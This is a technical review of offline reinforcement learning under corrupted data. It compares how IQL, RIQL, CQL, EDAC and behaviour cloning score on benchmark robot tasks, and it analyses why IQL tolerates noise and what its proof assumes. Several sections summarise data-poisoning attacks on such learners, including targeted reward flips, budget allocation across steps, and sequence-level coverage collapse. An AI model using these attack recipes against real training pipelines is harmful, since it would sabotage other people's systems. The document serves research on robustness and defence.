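| MSG | −1 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 7.6 |
| CQL | 22 | 87 | 94 | 54 | 64.2 |
| SQL | 16 | 86 | 96 | 83 | 70.3 |
| IQL | 55 | 93 | 94 | 83 | 81.5 |
| RIQL | 86 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95.3 |

On these logs, RIQL and IQL still perform best and the ensembles worst, but the most damaging component is now the state for every value-learning algorithm. IQL scores 83 with noisy next states, compared with 18.6 on medium-replay, so its best-known weakness almost disappears.

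The benchmark changes the quality and quantity of the data together, so it isn't clear which makes the difference. Medium-expert logs contain much more competent behaviour than medium-replay logs, so an algorithm that falls back on copying does well even when its value estimates are poor. They are also several times larger, so the noise can average out more.

Cloning now beats CQL and performs about as well as SQL. When the log contains good demonstrations, a value-learning algorithm can gain less from the rewards, but corruption can hurt it just as much.

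### Lower and higher corruption rates

On Walker2d, Yang and colleagues varied the corruption rate from 0 to 0.5. EDAC and MSG already performed much worse at 0.1 when the noise was in the states, rewards or next states. At that rate, a training batch of 256 rows contains about 26 altered ones, which is evidently enough to cause this drop. Removing most of the errors from a log is therefore not enough to make either method work well.

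RIQL held up best across the range, especially with noisy rewards and next states. It did worst with noisy states, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an additional distribution shift, because the policy trains partly on states that the real robot never visits and then has to act in the states it does visit. Xu and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their own method, a robust decision transformer, declines at high rates of state corruption. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), which proposes a different optimiser for IQL and RIQL, also starts from the observation that the performance of both still drops significantly when states, or all components together, are corrupted.

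Mixed corruption reduces the differences between algorithms. At rates of 0.1 and 0.2, RIQL was still clearly ahead in Yang and colleagues' experiments, CQL nearly matched IQL, and SQL coped with the lower rate but failed at the higher one. Yang, Wang and colleagues then corrupted all four components at a rate of 0.3, which leaves only 24% of the rows intact. The random version of that test gave these scores:

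| Robot | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 13.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Hopper | 18.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 25.3 | 22.5 |

RIQL leads cloning by about four points on each robot, and its spread on Hopper is 10 points. In the single-component tests, it led by an average of 36 points. So its advantage seems to depend on most entries in each row being correct, so that they can outweigh the wrong one.

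The same group also reports single-component scores for the older algorithms. These scores and their standard deviations match Yang and colleagues' to the decimal, so they are evidently copied and do not count as a replication.

### Smaller logs

Xu and colleagues provide a more independent test, though the two papers share some authors. With 10% of the locomotion data, RIQL averages 13.7 over the three robots and the three kinds of random corruption, compared with 9.1 for cloning and 7.9 for CQL. RIQL still leads, but none of the three policies is of much use at these scores. When Kitchen and Adroit are included, cloning leads with an average of 31.1, followed by RIQL at 29.3 and CQL at 3.8. The Adroit logs contain expert behaviour, which suits cloning.

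On HalfCheetah, most of the apparent vulnerability to corruption in the small-data results comes from a shortage of data. Behavior cloning scores 35.8 with the full log and 2.4 with 10% of it, although the states and actions are clean in both cases. The two effects are harder to separate for the value-learning algorithms because they use every component, so no corrupted setting can serve as a clean baseline.

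### AntMaze

Yang and colleagues ran tests on two medium and two large mazes from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal. They used their reduced corruption rate of 0.2 and weaker noise in the states and next states.

Cloning, EDAC and the decision transformer scored zero in all 16 settings. CQL averaged 5.2, IQL 19.4 and RIQL 34.5. Cloning can't solve the four mazes even with clean data, so its zeros don't show a collapse under corruption. Houssaini and colleagues list its clean scores on the same mazes as 0, 1, 0 and 0. The logs consist mostly of wandering, and cloning cannot identify which parts lead to the goal.

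IQL's clean scores in the same list average 53, so here the corruption does account for most of the drop. Averaged over the four mazes, the results for the three algorithms that learned anything are:

| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted | s' corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| IQL | 4.8 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 |
| RIQL | 20.7 | 47.8 | 33.0 | 36.6 |

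In AntMaze, as in locomotion, IQL loses almost nothing to action noise. But corrupted rewards, which it tolerated well in locomotion, do about as much damage as corrupted states. This is probably because the noise is much larger relative to the true rewards. A Hopper step earns around 3, and nearly every step's reward carries some information about how well the robot is moving. In AntMaze the only true reward is a 1 at the goal, and the noise spreads values between -30 and 30 over a fifth of the dataset, which makes the goal reward hard to pick out.

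CQL's pattern is the reverse of the one in locomotion, and it now tolerates corrupted next states best. The smaller noise in the next states is probably part of the reason. The average also comes mostly from the two medium mazes, and on one of them CQL scored 37.5 with a spread of 28.6, which suggests that some runs learned the maze and others learned nothing.

### Random actions in OGBench

In 2026, Houssaini and colleagues tested newer algorithms on two tasks from OGBench, a more recent collection of offline tasks. In one, a robot arm moves a cube, and in the other, the four-legged robot crosses a large maze. They replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with uniformly random ones and reported success rates averaged over three late checkpoints.

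The paper's own algorithm, DriftQL, has a policy network that proposes several actions for each state. Training pulls every proposal towards the logged action, pushes the proposals apart to keep them varied, and favours those with high Q-values. On the cube task, DriftQL performed best at every level of randomness. On the maze, ReBRAC, an older method that combines Q-learning with a penalty for departing from the logged actions, did better at the milder levels, but DriftQL overtook it at 40%.

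Houssaini and colleagues changed how the data were collected, so the robot carried out the random actions and the log correctly records them with their real consequences. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the logged action differs from the one the robot carried out, so the reward and next state belong to an action that is no longer in that row. Houssaini and colleagues' experiment is therefore not a test of action corruption at higher rates, although it looks like one.

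Accurately recorded random actions and false records affect a cloning algorithm similarly, because both give it bad examples. The difference matters much more for a value-learning algorithm. It can learn from an accurate record of a random action what happens when the robot does something unusual, which is information offline logs often lack, but a false record teaches it something wrong about the environment. The OGBench results therefore show that some newer methods can learn from erratic behaviour, but provide little evidence of how those methods would handle errors in the record. They also cover only two tasks, which Houssaini and colleagues picked because the competing methods already did well there on clean data.

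### How far to trust the numbers

Four seeds are few for algorithms this unstable. CQL scores 19.9 on HalfCheetah with noisy actions (spread 21.3), and IQL scores 69.7 on Hopper with noisy rewards (spread 18.8). With spreads this large, the difference between IQL and CQL under reward corruption (59.1 against 57.6) is too small to rank them. The collapse of the ensembles is much clearer, since EDAC's scores with noisy states or next states are all between −0.2 and 2.1, with spreads of half a point or less.

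Results for the same method also differ between laboratories. Yang and colleagues report an average of 34.0 on the 12 random settings for UWMSG, a variant of MSG that gives uncertain rows less weight, while Yang, Wang and colleagues report 27.5. Most of the gap comes from noisy actions, where the scores are 61.2 and 31.5 on Walker2d and 82.0 and 53.4 on Hopper. Because one method's average can differ by 6.5 points under nominally identical conditions, a lead of five or six points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

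Training time also matters. Xu and colleagues trained the value-learning methods for one million steps, a third as long as Yang and colleagues did, and got different RIQL scores on the full locomotion logs. Based on the learning curve under action corruption, Xu and colleagues suggest that RIQL may need longer training. However, Yang and colleagues' learning curves show several baselines getting worse as training goes on, so stopping earlier might have raised those baselines' scores.

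The benchmark also uses a slightly modified version of IQL. The official implementation outputs a distribution over actions, but Yang and colleagues use a version that outputs a single action because they found that it generally does better on corrupted data. This makes IQL a stronger baseline and the comparison with RIQL fairer to IQL.

RIQL's tuning works in the other direction. RIQL has three settings of its own: the number of Q-networks, how low an estimate to take from them, and the error size above which the loss treats an error as an outlier. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations and chose one for each pairing of robot and corruption type, using nine different combinations across the 12 random-corruption cases. IQL kept the same two settings throughout.

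Choosing the best of many noisy results overstates how good the chosen one is. If all 24 combinations were equally good, and the published spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the best four-run average would exceed the true value by about one standard deviation, which for RIQL is 4 points on average. RIQL leads IQL by 16.4 points overall and by 39 with noisy next states, so this effect can't explain the whole advantage. It could explain some of the smaller differences, such as the six-point difference between them with noisy states.

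A user with a corrupted log would also find it hard to tune RIQL in the same way. The best settings depend on which component is corrupted, which the user may not know, and scoring candidate settings requires a clean simulator or a real robot. Yang and colleagues do suggest default settings for mixed corruption, with five Q-networks, and the results with those settings would be a better guide to RIQL's performance in practice than the 60.0 in the main table.

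## Is adversarial corruption worse than random corruption?

Adversarial corruption is worse on average, but most of the difference comes from corrupted actions. Yang and colleagues repeated their 12 medium-replay tests with adversarial attacks at the same rate and scale. IQL's average fell from 43.6 with random corruption to 33.1 with adversarial corruption, CQL's fell from 35.5 to 26.6, and the other five algorithms also scored lower. The table splits these averages by component, with the random score first and the adversarial score second.

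| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted | s' corrupted | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 → 22.9 | 25.7 → 11.6 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 23.8 → 23.8 | 23.7 → 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 → 12.4 | 77.1 → 33.4 | 15.2 → 39.6 | 0.7 → 1.2 | 23.5 → 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 21.9 | 20.3 → 26.6 | 7.2 → −0.3 | 17.0 → 13.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 → 48.3 | 50.8 → 19.0 | 57.6 → 38.3 | 9.9 → 1.0 | 35.5 → 26.6 |
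| SQL | 3.3 → 6.1 | 64.1 → 31.3 | 42.6 → 59.6 | 25.0 → 10.7 | 33.8 → 26.9 |
| IQL | 33.5 → 34.4 | 63.3 → 31.0 | 59.1 → 57.8 | 18.6 → 9.3 | 43.6 → 33.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 → 52.2 | 72.7 → 53.8 | 70.5 → 65.0 | 57.6 → 54.0 | 60.0 → 56.2 |

(The published adversarial mean for SQL is 25.8, but its 12 scores average 26.9.)

The attack on actions lowers every algorithm's score more than random noise does, and it accounts for about three-quarters of IQL's total fall. The attack on next states also does more harm than noise, except to behavior cloning, which doesn't use next states, and EDAC, whose score was already almost zero. When states are corrupted, every algorithm does at least slightly better under attack than under random noise. When rewards are corrupted, EDAC, MSG and SQL do better under attack, while CQL, IQL and RIQL do worse.

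Some scores are much higher under the state attack than under random noise. CQL rises from 19.4 to 61.8 on Walker2d and from 42.8 to 78.0 on Hopper. When ε doubles, CQL still averages 58 under attack on those two robots, compared with 21 under random noise. RIQL is less consistent, rising from 28.4 to 70.0 on Walker2d but falling from 62.4 to 50.8 on Hopper. Yang and colleagues also tuned RIQL separately for the adversarial tests, and on Walker2d they changed the setting that controls how its loss treats outliers from 0.1 to 1.0, so some of the Walker2d gain may come from the tuning.

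### The same pattern with a different surrogate

Xu and colleagues ran both versions of each attack on their nine tasks with small logs, using IQL instead of EDAC as the surrogate. These are their averages:

| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 27.2 → 31.2 | 26.6 → 6.3 | 38.9 → 38.9 |
| RIQL | 25.4 → 32.0 | 28.0 → 19.2 | 34.7 → 39.2 |
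| Decision transformer | 46.0 → 48.4 | 38.5 → 22.1 | 50.9 → 54.7 |

Again, only attacking actions does more harm than random noise. The decision transformer loses 16 points and behavior cloning loses 20, while scores with corrupted states or rewards stay level or rise a little. The two papers share authors and most of their method, but their agreement at least suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of surrogate. CQL's gain under the state attack does not reappear, but CQL averages below 5 in all of these tests, so they are weak evidence about it.

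The adversarial attack on actions probably has a different effect from random noise because the noise largely cancels out over similar states. The attack moves each action in the direction that lowers the surrogate's value estimate, and that direction is likely to be similar for similar states. If it moves 30% of the actions by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average action shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, and collecting more data doesn't remove the shift.

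Doubling ε would double that shift, and scores under attack at ε = 2 are very low. On Walker2d and Hopper, RIQL averages 88 with random action noise of that size but 16 under attack, while IQL drops from 73 to 12. No algorithm averages more than about 16 under attack, so RIQL's modifications to IQL offer almost no protection against it.

It is less clear why the state attack is milder than random noise. One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that the attack mostly affects states that a competent policy seldom reaches, so errors learned about them may rarely matter. The attack moves the logged state towards one where the surrogate gives the logged action a low score, perhaps a posture from which the robot is about to fall. Random noise moves states in every direction, including towards states that the policy does visit.

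When all four components are corrupted at once, adversarial corruption is usually worse than random corruption. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested both at a corruption rate of 0.3. Averaged over the three robots, IQL scored 20.8 with random corruption and 15.7 with adversarial corruption, and RIQL scored 23.3 and 17.3. But IQL did better with adversarial corruption on Walker2d (16.6 against 12.4), and RIQL did better with it on Hopper (24.7 against 22.5, with a spread of several points in both cases).

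### Why flipped rewards often do limited harm

The reward attack leaves an average logged reward of (1 − c(1 + ε)) · r. At c = 0.3, as calculated earlier, this is 0.4r for ε = 1 and 0.1r for ε = 2, so the best policy stays the best on average. With ε = 1, an attacker who picks rows at random would have to flip more than half of the rewards to reverse the ordering.

A learner with a finite log also has to estimate that average from noisy examples. For a given step, the logged reward is either r or −εr, and its standard deviation is (1 + ε) · r · √(c(1 − c)). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean and squaring the result gives roughly how many near-identical steps a learner must average before the error in its estimate is no larger than the estimate itself. The table shows these calculations for a true reward of 3, which is typical of Hopper, alongside the mean scores on Walker2d and Hopper.

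| Reward corruption, c = 0.3 | Mean logged reward | Standard deviation | Steps to average | EDAC | SQL | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign flip, ε = 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 39 | 68 | 58 | 65 | 75 |
| Random, ε = 1 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 21 | 3 | 43 | 70 | 68 | 84 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 2.1 | 19.0 | 82 | 4 | 21 | 50 | 59 | 83 |
| Sign flip, ε = 2 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 189 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 24 | 58 |

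By this measure, the sign flip at ε = 1 is the mildest of the four corruptions and the sign flip at ε = 2 is the harshest. All five algorithms score lowest under the sign flip at ε = 2. EDAC and SQL score highest under the one at ε = 1, which explains how an "adversarial" attack can harm them less than noise. Random rewards reach a magnitude of 30, about ten times a true Hopper reward, and EDAC performs poorly with them at either scale.

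CQL, IQL and RIQL fit this pattern less well, since they score slightly higher with random rewards at ε = 1 than with flipped ones. The difference is 12 points for CQL and nine for RIQL, but IQL's two-point difference is too small to mean anything. Perhaps a few enormous errors harm these algorithms less than a weakened signal does. MSG scores between 16 and 26 in all four cases.

A small example illustrates why the sign flip is much harder to handle with ε = 2 than with ε = 1. Suppose good behaviour produces ten near-identical steps, each with a 30% chance of a flipped reward. With ε = 1, their average logged reward is negative only if at least six rewards are flipped, which happens about 5% of the time. With ε = 2, four flips are enough, so the average is negative about 35% of the time, even though the expected reward is still positive.

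All of this assumes that the attacker chooses rows at random. An attacker who flipped rewards only in the best episodes could reverse the ranking of good and bad behaviour without altering more rows.

### How far the attack is from the worst case

The state results show that the benchmark attack can fall well short of the worst case. Every randomly altered state lies within the range that the attacker is allowed to use. An attacker who knew which alterations did the most harm could always fall back on the random ones, so the true worst case can't leave an algorithm with a higher average score than random noise does. But CQL averages 48.3 under the state attack and 23.7 under noise. (The argument doesn't carry over to rewards, because the sign flip and the random draw use different ranges.)

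The benchmark attack falls short because it only lowers a fixed surrogate's Q estimate, which need not reduce the return of the policy the victim learns. In the state attack, each altered row pairs a poor action with a good outcome, so training raises the victim's value for the same state-action pair that has a low surrogate estimate. The damage depends on whether the victim's policy ever comes near that state, which the search doesn't factor in.

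The adversarial scores are therefore only upper limits on worst-case performance. A certified defence proves a lower limit, which no attack within a stated budget can push performance below. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an adversary who changes transitions after they have been recorded, and a stronger one who interferes during data collection, sees the whole history and can alter any number of steps in a trajectory. The benchmark attacks only change data that have already been recorded.

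### Attacks that choose what to alter

Several papers have tested attacks that use their corruption budget more selectively. Like the benchmark attacks, these don't need a trigger, which is a hidden signal at test time that sets off the bad behaviour.

For rewards, the most direct comparison is in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It compares randomly inverting 30% of the rewards with a targeted attack that has the same budget, and finds the targeted attack generally more effective on the D4RL benchmark. The targeted attack concentrates on the policies that the data support and the state-action pairs that matter most to those policies, where an offline learner gets most of its information.

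*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) separates the effect of an alteration's direction from the effect of which steps are altered. It compares four attacks on Walker2d, where CQL earned a return of 3,718 on clean data. In the most concentrated setting, random noise reduced the return to 3,152, and harmful changes to randomly chosen steps reduced it to 2,129. Equally limited harmful changes to steps where the value estimate had a large error reduced it to 929. A shared budget that gave the largest changes to the steps with the largest errors reduced it to 681. Choosing the steps therefore did about as much additional damage as choosing the direction, but the benchmark recipe only chooses the direction.

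IQL lost much less than CQL in the same setting, falling from 1,779 to 1,197 under the strongest attack. But its clean return is less than half of CQL's and far below what other papers report for IQL on this robot, so the comparison is weak. The attacks also rank less consistently than Qiu and colleagues suggest. In three of the seven settings for IQL, harmful changes to random steps did more damage than equally limited changes to selected steps. Their method also optimises the distortion of the value estimates as a stand-in for the final return.

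Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, corrupt short sequences instead of single steps. Their attack finds rare patterns of behaviour in the log and alters them to resemble common ones, which leaves the learner with few examples of the rare behaviour. The attack aims to reduce coverage, which is how often the log contains what the target policy would do. If an action is up to C times as common under the target policy as in the log, a sequence of l such actions can be up to Cˡ times as common. With C = 2 and five steps, the ratio can reach 32. The upper bound on the value error grows at the same rate, though the actual error may be much smaller.

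Altering 1% of the data, with changes limited to 5% of the original magnitude, reduced returns by an average of 83% across four algorithms and four tasks (the three simulated robots and a driving simulator with image inputs). When the attacker could also use features from a trained agent, the average reduction was 90%. An attacker with access to only 1% of the log still cut CQL's return on Walker2d by 70%. In a separate comparison, altering the rare sequences did more harm than deleting them, so the false entries must do damage beyond the loss of coverage.

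These losses are far larger per altered row than any the benchmark attacks produce, and one of them is hard to believe without a replication. Behaviour cloning's score on Hopper fell from 3,450 to 384. Cloning fits an average over the whole log, and in Yang and colleagues' tests it lost only about half its score when an attack moved 30% of the actions by up to a full standard deviation. It isn't obvious how small changes to 1% of the rows could do more damage than that. Zhou and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs for these results, so it's unclear how much of the fall could be due to unstable training.

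An attacker can also design the altered data around the learner's own training updates. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) does this with gradient matching, which crafts training examples to push a model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. This comes closer to attacking what the victim learns, but the paper targets agents that use a learned model of the environment and fine-tune it on newly collected data. These papers report no comparable result for EDAC, RIQL or decision transformers, so the benchmark's ranking of those methods under attack has been tested against value-lowering searches and sign flips, but not against an attacker who adapts to each method.

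## Why does implicit Q-learning tolerate corrupted data?

Among the existing value-learning algorithms that Yang and colleagues compared, IQL had the highest average score on the medium-replay logs under both random and adversarial corruption. It trains a Q-network, a V-network and a policy, each with its own loss, and a wrong entry in the log affects each one differently. Most of the tolerance seems to come from the way IQL trains its policy, but the experiment supporting that conclusion has gaps, and the accompanying theorem relies on an assumption that removes the hardest part of the problem.

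### The three losses

For each logged row, Kostrikov and colleagues define the losses as follows:

Q loss: (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²

V loss: |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Policy loss: −exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)

The Q loss is ordinary regression towards the Q target, and the V loss is expectile regression. The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, the usual setting for the simulated robots, errors therefore get a weight of 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below. Suppose the log contains two actions equally often in some state, with Q values of 100 and 200. V would be 150 with ordinary regression (τ = 0.5), 170 with τ = 0.7 and 190 with τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the Q of the best logged action.

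Kostrikov and colleagues use separate Q and V networks to avoid mistaking lucky transitions for good actions. The Q-network averages over outcomes, and they then fit V to its estimates with an asymmetric loss that gives more weight to better actions. If they applied this loss directly to the Q targets, V would also give more weight to samples in which a mediocre action happened to lead somewhere good. The Q-network's averaging should also dampen random errors in r and s'.

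In the policy loss, Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better the logged action is than the state's estimated value. With β = 3, a row with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of e³, or about 20, and a row with an advantage of −1 gets about 0.05. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100. Setting β to 0 gives every row the same weight and turns IQL into behaviour cloning.

IQL does not use the policy in either of its value losses, so a policy that shifts towards an action whose value is overestimated cannot affect the Q target. In CQL and EDAC, the policy picks the action whose value goes into the Q target, so the same shift feeds the overestimate back into training.

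### What one wrong entry does

| Corrupted entry | Q loss | V loss | Policy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | Right target, wrong state | Trains V at the wrong state | Right action for the wrong state |
| a | Right target, wrong action | Uses the Q of an action nobody took | Wrong action to copy |
| r | Wrong target | Affected only through Q | True example, wrong weight |
| s' | Wrong target | Affected only through Q | True example, wrong weight |

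The Hopper step with a reward of 3 and a next state worth 250 has a target of 250.5. If random corruption replaces the reward with −30, the target falls to 217.5. If the Q-network effectively averages over 20 similar rows, its estimate falls by only 33/20, or 1.65. In raw reward units, with β = 3 and V unchanged, that multiplies the action's weight by e^(−4.95), or about 0.007. A single bad reward can therefore nearly remove a good action from the data that the policy copies. But the policy still trains on a real state-action pair, and the other actions logged in similar states are also real.

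A corrupted next state also distorts the target, and does so more strongly, because V(s') makes up nearly all of it. V is also trained only on logged states s, so the network may have to extrapolate at an altered s'.

The Q-network matters here because it averages over similar rows. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses a related method for tasks in which the policy must reach a given goal, but that method has no Q-network and computes each row's weight from V(s') − V(s) in the same row. A corrupted s' would therefore change its own row's weight directly.

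Errors in the state s or action a damage the examples the policy imitates. As in behavior cloning, random action noise tends to average out when the log holds enough similar states. Corrupted states are harder to average out because they pair a reasonable action with a state where it may be wrong, and the log may hold no correct examples from similar states to offset the error.

### Taking IQL apart

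To find out which part of IQL matters most, Yang and colleagues trained four variants on Hopper and Walker2d logs with mixed corruption, at a rate of 0.1 and a scale of 1.

| Variant | Value learning | Policy learning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | Expectile regression | Weighted imitation | Best of the four |
| IQL, τ = 0.5 | V is the average Q of logged actions | Weighted imitation | Lower |
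| No expectile regression | Q target is r + γQ(s', π(s')) | Weighted imitation | Lower |
| Q gradient | Expectile regression | Adjusts the policy to maximise Q(s, π(s)) | Near zero, well below cloning |

The most informative variant drops expectile regression and evaluates the policy's own actions in the Q target. This brings back the feedback loop that IQL was designed to avoid, yet the variant still learns something useful. The Q-gradient variant keeps IQL's value learning intact but collapses. Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised policy learning is the key to IQL's robustness. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* credits the whole design, including expectile regression, but expectile regression plays a smaller role in the ablation.

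Expectile regression should raise scores with or without corruption. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate its benefit in a U-shaped maze, using a log of one successful trajectory and 99 random ones. When V is the average over logged actions, the estimated values fall to nearly zero a short distance from the goal, because most logged actions don't lead to it. With τ = 0.95, the estimates are close to the optimal values. The log records every action accurately, so the example is about poor behaviour, not corruption.

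It is less clear that the ablation isolates tolerance to corruption.

 

Yang and colleagues do not report testing the Q-gradient variant on clean data, and it might well fail there too. No term in IQL's losses lowers Q for actions missing from the data, so a policy that maximises Q will tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated. The collapse shows that a policy trained on IQL's values needs some constraint to keep it close to the data, but it does not show that corruption is the reason.

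Weighted imitation isn't the only way to keep the policy close to the logged data. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that maximises Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a|s), where the second term rewards staying near the logged action. On clean data, this method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's value functions, the two methods scored about the same on Hopper, at 52 and 53, but on a HalfCheetah log with more varied behaviour the new method scored 101 against 71. Park and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation doesn't make full use of the value function. That could be an advantage on a corrupted log, since a policy that relies less on the values should be less affected by errors in them. The ablation didn't include this intermediate method, so it doesn't show whether weighted imitation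 would keep its lead.

Results from the wider benchmark also complicate the explanation, because they show that supervised policy learning is neither necessary for tolerance nor enough to guarantee it. CQL trains its policy to maximize Q values, yet it nearly matched IQL under the same mixed corruption, presumably because its penalty lowers the values of actions missing from the dataset. SQL uses weighted imitation, but with noisy states it scored far below behavior cloning.

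### Why copying limits the damage

With the single-action policy that Yang and colleagues use, maximising the weighted log-probability amounts to minimising a weighted squared error. If the log contains actions a₁, a₂ and so on for a given state, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the best output is

π(s) = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weights are exponentials, so they are always positive and the policy's output is a weighted average of the logged actions. Suppose a motor accepts torques from −1 to 1 and the log holds torques of 0.2 and 0.6 for some state. The policy's output stays between 0.2 and 0.6 however wrong the value estimates are. A policy that maximises Q can choose any torque the motor accepts, and will apply full torque if a corrupted target gives that action the highest estimated value. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* gives the same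 reason for choosing weighted imitation, which keeps the policy inside the convex hull of the logged actions (the set of all their weighted averages).

This protection applies only to states that the log covers, and a network can output anything in a posture it has never trained on. Corrupted actions also shift the range of logged actions. Blending two good actions can also produce a bad one, as when one logged driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right.

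Staying within the range doesn't guarantee that IQL will match cloning's score, either. With random noise in the next states, IQL scored within two points of cloning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, as expected if the weights had become uninformative. On Hopper it did far worse than cloning. Very uneven weights could explain the difference. If badly wrong values give a few arbitrary rows weights near the cap and the rest almost none, the policy learns mostly from those few rows.

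### A theorem about the damage

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return IQL loses to corruption (Theorem 3 in their paper). For β = 1,

V(clean) − V(corrupted) ≤ [√(2M) · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · (√e₁ + √e₂) + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √(Mζ/N)

V(clean) and V(corrupted) are the values of the policies IQL learns from the clean and corrupted logs. R_max is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of rows. The imitation errors e₁ and e₂ measure the policy network's error in copying its weighted examples in each case, and they usually shrink as the log grows. M measures coverage, in that no state-action pair may be more than M times as common under the policy IQL tries to imitate as in the data.

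The cumulative corruption ζ is the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζᵢ' over all rows. For row i, ζᵢ measures corruption in rewards and next states as the most it can change the expected Q target, for any action and value function. ζᵢ' measures corruption in states and actions as the largest factor by which the action probabilities in the corrupted log differ from those of the behaviour policy. With no corruption, ζᵢ is 0 and ζᵢ' is 1, so the row adds nothing to ζ.

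The proof of the corruption term compares the two policies IQL would learn from the clean and corrupted logs if it imitated perfectly. In each policy, an action's probability is proportional to its probability in the corresponding log multiplied by the exponential of its advantage.

1. The performance difference lemma expresses the gap in value between two policies as an average advantage over the states that one of them visits, divided by 1 − γ. Since no Q value exceeds R_max / (1 − γ), the gap is at most R_max / (1 − γ)² times the average distance between the policies' action probabilities.
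2. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(2 · KL), where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The square root in the final bound comes from this step.
3. The coverage assumption replaces the average over visited states with an average over logged rows, at the cost of a factor M.
4. In each row, a change of ζᵢ in the Q target multiplies the imitation weight by at most e^ζᵢ. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the row contributes an amount proportional to ζᵢ plus log ζᵢ'.

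Step 4 describes the mechanism from the ablation mathematically. Value errors can affect the policy only by changing the weights on logged actions, so a bounded change in the target produces a bounded change in the policy.

### The theorem and the experiments

The corruption term vanishes with more data only if ζ grows more slowly than N, as it would if the number of bad rows stayed fixed. The benchmark corrupts a fixed 30% of rows, so ζ grows in proportion to N and the term stays the same as the log grows.

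The bound is also far too large to explain the scores. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 and the highest possible value is 100 · R_max, so the corruption term is 200 · √(Mζ/N) times the highest possible value. The bound can be informative only if that multiple is below 1, which requires ζ/N to be less than 1/40,000 even with perfect coverage (M = 1). The Hopper medium-replay log has 402,000 rows, so its total ζ would have to stay below about 10. Flipping a single reward from 3 to −3 changes one target by 6 and adds at least 12 to ζ. In raw reward units, one such flip is enough to make the bound uninformative, and the benchmark flips about 120,000 rewards.

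The treatment of states and actions is also hard to apply to robots. ζᵢ' compares the probabilities of each action, but in a continuous state space almost every state occurs once, with one logged action. If the definition is taken literally, every other action has zero probability in the log, so the ratio is infinite even before any corruption. The definition makes sense for a small problem in which the log contains every state and action many times.

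The most serious gap is that Yang and colleagues assume IQL has already found the optimal value function, which both ideal policies in the proof use. Corruption therefore enters the proof only through a single wrong reward or transition in each weight. In training, a wrong target also changes V, which changes the targets of earlier steps, back through the episode. If corruption lowered every reward by 1, the error in the theorem would be 1 per row, but the learned values would fall by up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

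Yang and colleagues defend the assumption with an argument that requires unlimited data and τ approaching 1, whereas the experiments use finite logs and τ = 0.7. The argument also relies on the more robust regression loss that they introduce in RIQL, and on errors in the Q target that average zero. Noise in the next state can average zero and still cause errors in the Q target that don't, because V is not a linear function of the state. For example, a good Hopper posture is worth more than the average of two random departures from it if either departure means a fall. The assumption is therefore least likely to hold when next states are corrupted, which is also when IQL does worst on average. The theorem supports the explanation of why copying limits the damage from given value errors, but it doesn't show that those errors stay small.

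Ye and colleagues prove a better rate for a different algorithm, which gives less weight to rows with few similar rows in the log. Its corruption term is of order ζ/n, where n is the number of episodes. Under ordinary least squares, the total squared error can grow in proportion to ζ, so the error can grow with √ζ. An adversary can exploit isolated rows most easily, because nothing else in the log constrains the fit there. Reducing their weight removes the square root, and for problems with a linear structure the result matches the best possible dependence on ζ. However, the method requires the value of ζ in advance, which someone with a corrupted log would rarely know.

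### Losses that no algorithm can avoid

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how much of the loss a better algorithm could recover in linear problems, where d numerical features of a state-action pair determine its expected reward and next-state probabilities. An adversary with unlimited control over a fraction c of the rows can make every algorithm lose at least an amount of order d · H · c on some problem, where H is the episode length, even if the adversary changes only rewards.

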